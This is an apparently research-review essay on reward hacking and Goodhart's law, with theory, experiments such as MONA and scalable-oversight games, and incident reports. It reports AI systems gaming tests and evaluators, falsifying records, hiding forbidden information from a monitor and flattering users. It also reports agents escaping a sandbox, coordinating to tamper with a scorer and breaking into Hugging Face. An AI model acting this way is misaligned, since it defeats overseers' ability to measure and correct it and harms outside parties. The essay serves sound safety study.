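A weaker definition, which fits this case better, counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true objective than some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired by its method isn't hackable in this sense. This is a more realistic goal, but it guarantees only that people won't be worse off than under the reference policy.

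*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the strict result to systems that plan with a slightly wrong model of the world. Such a system can prefer a worse policy even if its reward is exactly right, and restricting it to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that this can be avoided. However, the paper derives a limit on how far ahead a system can plan before the resulting errors exceed a chosen size. This matters for Christiano's story, in which people rely on machines to forecast the results of their decisions.

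### Stopping early

If almost every proxy is hackable, people might still use one and stop in time. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when to stop. (Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

In a geometric model, the proxy and the true reward point in different directions. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. Eventually the system reaches the edge of what is possible and has to follow it. It moves along the edge in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward. Each later turn takes it further from the proxy's original direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as optimisation continues.

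In simulations, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization for the proxy increased, which is common enough to worry about. But the pairs were random, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens with proxies that people choose carefully.

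The stopping rule uses only the proxy and an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. People stop optimising when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, they stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate. The system is then moving more than 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction, so a true reward 30 degrees from the proxy on the other side might be falling.

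The rule prevented a decline in every simulated case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the limit might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

People applying this rule must know beforehand how wrong their proxy could be, but unlike in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, they don't have to see the omitted attribute while the system is running. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the way the proxy was learned. If the estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection. In Christiano's story, experts would have to make these judgements while they still understood factories, before they needed the estimate. An estimate made for simple factories might be badly wrong for the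 later ones.

### Where the errors are

A stopping rule is useful only if the true reward improves before it declines. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as a single parameter increases the strength of optimisation, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. So people who see a decline after an initial improvement should lower the parameter, because optimising harder won't reverse the decline.

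*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why optimising a proxy may never improve the true reward. It compares two proxies, each with a largest error of 0.9, for a system with five possible outputs and a true reward of about 0.31 before optimisation. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that the system rarely produces. Optimising it first raises the true reward to about 0.67, but strong optimisation then lowers it to 0.40. The other proxy overrates the output that the system already produces half the time, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start. Early stopping would help with the first proxy, but the only good time to intervene with the second is before optimisation begins.

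Rare, very large errors are a particular problem. Suppose a measured score is the true value plus an error, and people keep only the highest scorers. These really are good if huge errors are much rarer than huge true values, but they are mostly mistakes if huge errors are more common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how the largest errors are distributed. Further optimisation becomes useless in some cases and harmful in others. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that there is also a benign case, in which further optimisation stays useful.

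Earlier proofs of this kind assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true value. That assumption fails for a factory that falsifies its records only when it has something to hide. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and still distinguishes the three cases.

Developers commonly limit optimisation by penalising a language model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty may fail if very large errors in the reward are common enough. A model could then earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the earlier version. When extreme errors are rarer, loosening the penalty can keep making the model more useful. Extreme errors seemed to be rare enough in the learned reward models they examined, but they warn that this may not be true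 of future sources of reward.

It is hard to find out in advance which case applies. If an enormous error affects one action in a million, a random sample of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of missing it. A system that searches for the highest score is much more likely to find it.

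## Experiments: do systems learn to look good, and do the remedies work?

Researchers have run experiments on two questions that theorems about proxies don't answer: how far a developer can safely optimize a particular language model, and whether the people who rate its answers would notice if the answers got worse. They have also tested several interventions that might have changed Christiano's story. Many of their models are small or date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how a failure works than of how today's systems behave.

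### Pushing a learned reward too far

When developers train a system on human feedback, the proxy is the reward model, which predicts people's ratings. Researchers who want to see when it stops being a good guide would need people to keep rating new answers throughout training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable values) and treated its scores as the true ones. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the results. Then they trained language models to score well on the smaller reward models and tracked the true scores of the language models' answers.

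It rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept going up. The simplest way to optimise is to have a language model write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence.) The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at *d* = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes when the model keeps the best of about 150 answers. It would have to choose from about 24 million to end up no better than it began. For reinforcement learning, log *d* takes the place of *d* inside the brackets.

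Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held for up to 60,000. A developer who measured α and β early could therefore have predicted the peak. Gao and colleagues also argue that simple random noise in the proxy would slow the improvement but never reverse it, so the small models must have had worse errors than random noise.

Larger reward models and more training data led to better true scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. This is mildly reassuring, because in failure stories more capable systems exploit a score sooner, but two small models are weak evidence of a trend. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn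 that this result may depend on their settings.

The decline also occurs with newer methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements as the truth and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well, though another simple curve fits about as well. Researchers know less about how much human data is enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find an explicit law for its effect.

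No person was fooled in these experiments. They treated another model's opinion as the true measure of quality, so any mistake that the large and small models shared would have counted as good quality.

### Training on approval, tested on people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people judged a model's work from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more when they judged correctly, and they didn't know whether the work came from before or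 after training.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on general ratings of chatbots and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. They did this to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
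|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after, so people approved more answers even though the answers were still wrong. People also spent slightly longer on each program after the models were trained, 558 seconds instead of 540, so they hadn't become careless.

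Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and concluded that faults in the set-up may explain much of this. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it couldn't recognise a correct answer. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to give one. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

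They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they went back to the short passages but kept the newer model, accuracy fell to about chance. The reward hacking didn't return, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. They didn't establish which of the other changes made the difference.

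Chandna and colleagues checked only one of the three settings this way, and they didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain that model. Wen's team told them that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators also work with limited information. The original paper doesn't mention this design choice.

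Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a system an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment shows little about how often ordinary training leads systems to do so. After their correction, the table's figures are weak evidence that this happens often.

In the corrected experiment, the model could raise its score by getting answers right, and it did. Christiano's factories also score well by doing good work during the boom, while people can still recognise it. The faulty set-up more closely resembles the later part of the story, because a judge who hasn't read the passage is in much the same position as an inspector who can't understand the factory. But even with such a judge, the newer model didn't turn to reward hacking.

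### Habits that the score did not choose

Christiano's story also assumes that systems keep pursuing their training objective, or something close to it, when their circumstances change. The experiments with human evaluators are weak evidence for this. Wen and colleagues trained models on two simple tests, and the models also produced wrong programs that passed new tests, which evaluators wrote after training. The models may have learned something general about looking correct, or only that programs should handle easy cases.

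In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to review invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. In this data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

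After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it almost never triggered a penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed and its performance dropped sharply. The rewritten text still carried the forbidden information in a form the monitor didn't recognise.

This may not be a simple outer alignment failure, although the model did what its training rewarded, which was to make correct decisions without visibly mentioning nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it behaved much the same way, still using nationality and leaving it out of the text. Farquhar and colleagues think the model probably already had a habit of not mentioning nationality, and that this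 habit shaped what it tried during training.

Ngo and colleagues may still be right that penalties can teach a system to misbehave more subtly, but this experiment doesn't show that happening, because the same subtlety appeared when a bonus replaced the penalty. The result fits better with Turner's view of reward as a chisel, whose effect depends on the material. Farquhar and colleagues make the related point that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model might exploit a reward in ways that training never directly encouraged.

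These experiments don't show what a system would pursue if it had far more power. A model that uses nationality to get loan decisions right has learned how to score well, but we can't tell from its decisions whether it would protect that score, some older habit, or nothing in particular.

### Rewarding a step before its results are in

Farquhar and colleagues ran the loan experiment to test a way of judging AI systems by their process. This method would change Christiano's story at the point where people start rewarding factories for their results. Christiano proposed something similar in 2014, and Rohin Shah, the senior author of the new work, had reviewed Christiano's failure story.

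MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase the reward for that action plus all the rewards that come later. MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds an overseer's opinion:

Ordinary training: choose action *t* to maximise *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)

MONA: choose action *t* to maximise *r*(*t*) + *approval*(*t*)

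The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made before anyone sees the results. The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from what the overseer considers promising instead of from trial and error.

Suppose an AI system picks a factory's auditor in January, and the factory publishes its results in December. Ordinary training rewards the January choice partly for the December results, so it favours whichever auditor leads to a good report. MONA rewards the choice based only on the overseer's opinion of that auditor in January. The system may know that a pliable auditor would still improve the report, but training gives it no reason to pick one.

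Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a model had to write ten tests for a programming task and then a program that passed them. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but far too easy, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model's measured score was lower but its programs were better. The rewards were identical in both cases, and the only difference was whether credit for passing the tests flowed back to the step in which the model wrote them. (The researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to leave room for improvement.)

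In the loan setting, the model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without using the applicant's nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The third setting was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The game ended when the camera saw a block go in, so the intended result was one block. By obstructing the camera, the agent could push in both. If pushing in one block takes 10 moves and obstructing the camera to push in both takes 25 (invented numbers), the agent earns 0.90 for the first and 1.75 for the second. Agents that learned from rewards far enough ahead found the route that obstructed the camera, but the agent trained with MONA didn't.

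The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried what looked like an easy substitute for human foresight, basing approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging model reached after reading the rewritten loan application. The system began using nationality again. The rule would be hard for a company to follow, because it would have to ignore sales figures when training the system that designs its factories.

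A system trained with MONA will also miss good ideas that nobody understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and would rather increase monitoring. But a company that waits until it needs MONA may by then be competing with rivals whose systems can find ideas that a MONA-trained system would miss.

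MONA also doesn't prevent single actions that look good but aren't, such as flattering answers, and it leaves the system with an incentive to win over whoever gives the approval. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough for people to judge.

An overseer might well approve each of the innocent-looking steps by which Christiano's machines take over. But under MONA, training wouldn't reward the system for combining them into a plan, because no early step would get credit for the takeover. That is an advantage over adding another audit, though a system that had already acquired the goal of taking over for some other reason might pursue it without that credit.

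### When the overseer is the weaker player

People who can't judge a step unaided might be able to with help from AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave people difficult questions and an unreliable AI assistant to talk to. People using the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. This early result was encouraging, but the assistant wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

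Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the other side is trying to win. They had language models play four games in which one model oversees another, and rated the players as in chess. In the Elo system, a player who is *g* points behind wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400)),

so someone 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. Each model had separate ratings for how well it played as overseer and as opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models. They then used the fitted curves to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

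| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success, 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so their lower rates may reflect more skill. Success falls further in all four games as the gap widens, with debate levelling off near 50%.

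The estimates already assume that people use the best available chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next, and so on up to the system people are worried about. Every check has to succeed. Whether a chain helps depends on how far the game favours the overseer when both sides have the same general ability.

Suppose the overseer is 400 points ahead when abilities are equal, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. A single check then succeeds 50% of the time, because the advantages cancel out. With two checks, each covers only half the gap and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. Three checks lower this slightly, to 56%. If the overseer has no such advantage, a single check succeeds only 9% of the time and a chain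 of two only 6%. (These numbers come from putting invented ratings into Engels and colleagues' formula.)

So designing tasks that favour the overseer may be more useful than adding more overseers. In debate, the judges improved with general ability but the debaters didn't, probably because the debaters were arguing against each other. In the code game, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did. The opponents became more likely to produce a fault that worked, but no better at hiding one that did.

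In Christiano's story, people need oversight to keep working for years. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this too. If each new round of oversight fails with probability *p*, and any failure is permanent, the chance that people are still in control after *k* rounds is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Even with a 10% chance of failure per round, it drops below half after seven rounds. The calculation assumes that neither people nor their opponent learns anything from one round to the next.

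The games are much simpler than real oversight. Models played the bad side because a prompt told them to, the hidden faults were often obvious to humans, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. Engels and colleagues also warn that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, much like the machines that act together at the end of Christiano's story.

### Asking a system what its cameras missed

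Better judgement won't help much if the evidence is false. In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a possible way round this, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. The idea is to get a model to report what it knows, even when the sensors show something else.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for the owner to follow, so she looks at a camera feed and rewards the system if the diamond still seems to be there. Then somebody steals the diamond and leaves the camera showing a perfect picture of it. The system may have predicted this, because it has to predict events in the vault to do its job. The owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

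She could train it to answer such questions using past cases in which she knows the truth. But the system might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to report what she would conclude from the camera feed. Both habits give the same answer and earn the same score in every case she can check, so more training on the same kind of question won't separate them. They differ only when the camera is wrong and she doesn't know it, which is when she needs the answer.

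*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) takes up the narrower problem of telling whether readings are good because things went well or because of tampering. This may be easier, because tampering sometimes goes wrong. Suppose a factory has ten sensors and a machine falsifies only seven of them. The sensors now disagree in a way they wouldn't if everything were fine, and investigators can learn from the pattern. A single yes-or-no reading wouldn't reveal this, but a single detailed video recording might. The paper calls this hope quite speculative and doesn't claim that people could reliably detect every case of tampering.

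The argument depends on failed attempts at tampering, and by the end of Christiano's story the machines predict sensor readings so well that few attempts fail. People would have to collect this evidence early, while the tampering is still clumsy, and hope that a detector built on it would recognise skilful tampering later.

Another approach is to use a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity. Researchers had built one to catch a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. Given a flawed program and a sound one, each picked at random, the probe would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models, it did little better than guessing.

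A detector that works on planted deception may therefore fail on deception that arises by accident. But a probe can find only what a model represents, and these small models often failed at the task. If a model didn't represent that its program was wrong, the probe had nothing to find. To test the owner's problem properly, researchers need cases in which they know that the model represents the error.

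### Handing alignment research to machines

Christiano expects the researchers in his story to use AI for alignment work, and researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since tested this on small problems.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of the problem humans face in supervising machines smarter than themselves. A weak model (the teacher) labels some data, often wrongly, and a stronger model (the student) learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to do as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, a student that reaches 70% using the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap.

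Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' two best-studied ideas also worked on mathematics and programming, but the other failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading idea on a full-size commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts. For example, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, which had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher.

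In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten familiar faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose training methods, try them on a small model for about half an hour at a time, and share their results. Each method's score combined three to five public benchmarks, and was zero if the method failed to improve even one of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents.

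The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Several independent measures were harder to satisfy without a real change in behaviour, and people in Christiano's story keep adding sensors for the same reason.

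For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six of these researchers closed 20% on average. Anthropic cautions that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. The agents' best deception method beat the best human proposal by a much smaller margin, 20%. Picking the best of many noisy results also inflates the agents' performance. The experiment does show that the agents can test ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model costs, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers earned.

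The last test is closest to what Christiano had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap on automated audits of the ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general index of ability, so the model being improved was barely stronger than the one helping it.

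Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their methods. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since the agents usually revealed their intentions in their written reasoning. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed anything that the model tends to overlook.

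The work first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later, narrower title suits the evidence better, because someone had already described each fault and built tests for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about work that has no such tests. It argues that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, so AI systems could produce a convincing but seriously flawed case that a new model is safe, even if no system was trying to sabotage the research. Neither the people nor the systems would notice the errors, and the developers would go ahead with false confidence.

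That would repeat Christiano's factory example, with research papers in place of quarterly reports. But a bad paper on alignment could weaken the checks on everything else. Automated researchers are most likely to help early in his story, when people can still write a test for what they want and can spend the time saved on problems they can't yet measure.

### The parts a laboratory cannot stage

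Researchers have reproduced the basic mechanism of the first frauds, in which a system raises its score while the quality of its work falls. In the programming tests and the camera game, they also reproduced tampering with the evaluation itself. In both, a prolonged search for reward was enough to produce the tampering, without anyone asking for deception. The evidence that ordinary training makes models better at fooling real people is weaker, because the main study's results may come from a faulty set-up.

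The later steps are much harder to test. No model in these experiments controlled the only record of what it had done, and the researchers could always stop the run and start again. A simulation could include a rule that nobody can correct the score after a takeover, but it wouldn't show whether real systems would recognise an opportunity to take over, or act on it together. The experiments also leave out the firms and governments that keep deploying machines because their rivals do.

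The stage at which every alarm sounds alike is also hard to study. Researchers need the right answers to measure how often a model misleads people. Wen and colleagues had answer keys, and Farquhar and colleagues had better tests in reserve. At that stage nobody has anything like these, so researchers can only imitate it by hiding answers from the evaluators and keeping a copy themselves.

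## Deployed systems: early failures and how developers responded

In Christiano's story, developers repair each early failure and carry on. Three cases at OpenAI are public in enough detail to compare with that pattern. In April 2025, the company released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. In June 2026, outside testers couldn't measure one of its models because the model cheated so often. In July 2026, hundreds of its AI agents broke into another company's systems while taking a test. Only the first involved a product that the public was using, while the other two came to light during testing.

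### When users' approval became a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was too sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings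 probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

A hypothetical example shows how adding a useful signal can make an objective worse. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever the ratings count for more than a third. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the danger comes from leaving something out of the proxy, whereas OpenAI's objective got worse because the company added something people do care about, which diluted a better signal.

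OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, including its standard tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The A/B result was weak evidence, because OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings from similar users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured it.

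The best warning came from "vibe checks", OpenAI's term for sessions in which experienced staff chat with each new model before its release. Some testers were concerned about the change in tone, and some said the model felt slightly off, but nobody reported sycophancy by name. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable quantitative results than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

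OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The new instructions treated only the symptom. Restoring the old model went further, because that model had been trained with the earlier balance of rewards. OpenAI also said it would change how it approves new models by adding tests for sycophancy, blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, and giving weight to testers' impressions even when quantitative results were good. It had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its training methods to steer the model away from flattery. But it didn't say it would stop using thumbs ratings as a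 reward, and it still described them as often useful.

The release decision had a lot of leverage, in the sense used earlier for Christiano's story. OpenAI could have acted alone, doing so would have meant a delay, and somebody had noticed that something was wrong. The repair was also unusually easy because users could recognise flattery in their own conversations and OpenAI still had a working older model. By the end of Christiano's story, people can't recognise the fault and have nothing to go back to.

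### Measuring a model that cheats

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time. To estimate this, METR gives the model over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's preliminary submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

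The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

According to Transformer, the lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

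Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. The correct figure depends on how many of the five it could have solved honestly, which nobody can tell because it didn't try. Leaving out the five gives 60%, but that figure rests on only half the tasks, and they may have been the easier half. In METR's test, leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

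People use such measurements to decide how much caution a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't reached this threshold and couldn't fully automate AI research, but it didn't regard any of its three estimates as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had given it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but OpenAI had a stake in the scores, and the trend would be most misleading about a model that had departed from it.

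The cheating is weaker evidence about what OpenAI's training rewarded. We would expect a model rewarded for passing tests by any means to cheat like this, but METR saw only the finished model, and it says that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had noticed the cheating and concealment and told METR about them, which suggests it would also notice worse behavior. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing what it found, and not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

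METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown signs of this. It had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR often saw it reasoning about the test environment. Misbehavior also drops in Christiano's story, where the small frauds stop before the end.

### Agents that studied their scorer

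Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for others to download. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment and prove its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data from the target program. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

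Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped this environment compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

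The agents spent much of their effort working out how OpenAI would score them. Within hours, they had found a way to generate the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never added that check.

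The agents therefore tried to make their cheating look legitimate. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks, and groups worked on replacing the target program with an easier one, altering their own records, or interfering with the scorer. Some agents deliberately ended their runs so the others could learn how the scorer reacted. Agents had falsified part of about 7% of the records examined, though only in small, easily spotted trials.

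The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to useful accounts. They seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the motive somewhat differently, emphasising that the agents were looking for solutions online. An agent that learns how to fool the scorer may be able to cheat on every task, whereas a stolen solution works for only one. Wijk and colleagues had good evidence for their interpretation in the written reasoning from about 1,300 runs, but they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they say were often unreliable.

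In Christiano's factory example, every new audit gives the factory something else to fake. At OpenAI, merely believing there was an extra check led the agents to move from faking their answers to faking the evidence of how they had found those answers.

### What the training objective explains

The strongest evidence of a misspecified objective comes from the models' training, which OpenAI reviewed after the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set the time. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and also earned a reward.

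OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Unauthorised probing of the environment also became more common in one of the runs behind the main model. The objective gave high scores to behaviour that OpenAI didn't want, which is a clear outer alignment failure.

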